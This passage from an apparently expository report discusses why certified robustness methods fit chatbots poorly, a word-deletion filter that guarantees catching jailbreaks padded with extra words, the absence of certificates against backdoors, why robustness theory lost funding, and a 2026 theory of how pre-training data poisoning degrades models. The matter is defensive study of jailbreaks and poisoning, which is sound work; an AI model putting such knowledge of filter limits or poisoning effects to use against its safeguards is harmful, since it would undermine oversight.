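Randomized smoothing depends on a fixed set of labels and a distance between inputs, and a chatbot has neither. Adding one word, such as "not", can reverse the meaning of a request, while a jailbreak can surround a request with hundreds of words without changing its meaning. A limit on the number of changed words would therefore not reliably separate edits that change the meaning from edits that don't.

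A chatbot's output makes certification just as hard. A classifier's answer is right or wrong, so p has a clear meaning. A chatbot can phrase the same answer in countless ways, and judges disagree about which answers are harmful. Certifying that its answer wouldn't change would be useless, since a good chatbot should respond differently to different wording. Certifying that it will never give a harmful answer would require a definition of harm precise enough for a proof.

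Researchers can get guarantees for language models by narrowing the problem. For example, suppose a filter labels each request as allowed or forbidden, and an attacker may add up to 10 words to the end of a forbidden request. The filter can check the full message and the 10 versions made by removing the last 1 to 10 words, and reject the message if any version is forbidden. One of these 11 versions must be the original request, so the filter still catches any request it would have caught without the extra words.

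This guarantee is real, but it doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request or spreads it over a long conversation. The filter also has 11 chances to block an innocent message. If each check had an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the filter would block about 10 percent of innocent messages. And the guarantee applies to what the filter labels as forbidden, so it doesn't help if the filter's definition of harm is poor.

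There is no general certificate of robustness to backdoors either. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that neither the detectors nor the improved removal methods provide one. A certificate would have to cover every possible trigger, and for a language model a trigger could be any text.

### Why robustness theory lost ground

Theoretical work may have declined because it lost its sponsors, or because researchers found after a decade that it wasn't producing enough to justify the effort. Nobody appears to have tested these explanations against each other, and no count of papers shows how far work on certified robustness declined.

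The main evidence of lost support is that DARPA's GARD program ended in 2024 and Open Philanthropy's 2025 call did not include certified robustness. A researcher who wanted to continue proving theorems about image classifiers would have had fewer places to apply for funding.

One argument is that theorists and sponsors both moved on because the research had poor returns. On this view, a decade of work on small changes to images had produced no classifier that people would trust against a determined attacker, and the mathematics didn't fit chatbots, which then became the most prominent systems.

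The second explanation has a weakness, which is that most of the defenses that failed had no proofs. Certificates don't break in the same way, and the ImageNet results that surprised Carlini suggest that certificates were still improving when attention shifted, although their goal mattered less once the field cared about language.

The dates could help separate the two explanations, lost funding and poor returns. If lost funding was the main cause, theorists paid through GARD should have slowed down around 2024, while those with other funding continued. If poor returns were, both groups should have slowed down together, probably earlier, when the best defenses leveled off or when ChatGPT appeared. Poor returns seem to better explain the general move away from defending image classifiers. For certified robustness, lost funding remains a plausible explanation, though a sponsor's decision to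 leave may have been a reasonable response to poor returns.

Theorists still work in the field, and some now study language models. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) ask how much a model's general quality falls as the share of poisoned text, ε, rises. In models they trained, the loss of quality roughly followed Cεᵃ, where C and a are constants for a given model and stage of training, and a wasn't a whole number.

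They prove that the exponent a should generally be 2 if everything in training responds smoothly to the poison. Cutting the poison by a factor of 100 would cut the damage by a factor of 10,000, so traces of poison would hardly matter. To explain the fractional exponents, they study a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. The rarer these examples are, the larger the number q. When the model's size and the amount of data grow in proportion, a equals q/(q + 2). When data is plentiful relative to the model's size, a equals 2 − 2/q.

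For q = 2, these formulas give 0.5 and 1. Cutting the poison by a factor of 100 would then cut the damage by a factor of only 10 or 100, so small amounts of poison matter much more than the smooth theory predicts. Halder and colleagues derived this result for a simple kind of regression. Their link to real language models depends on an assumption about training that they support with numerical evidence but don't prove. They also measure only general quality, so the theory doesn't apply to the number of documents an attacker needs for a backdoor.
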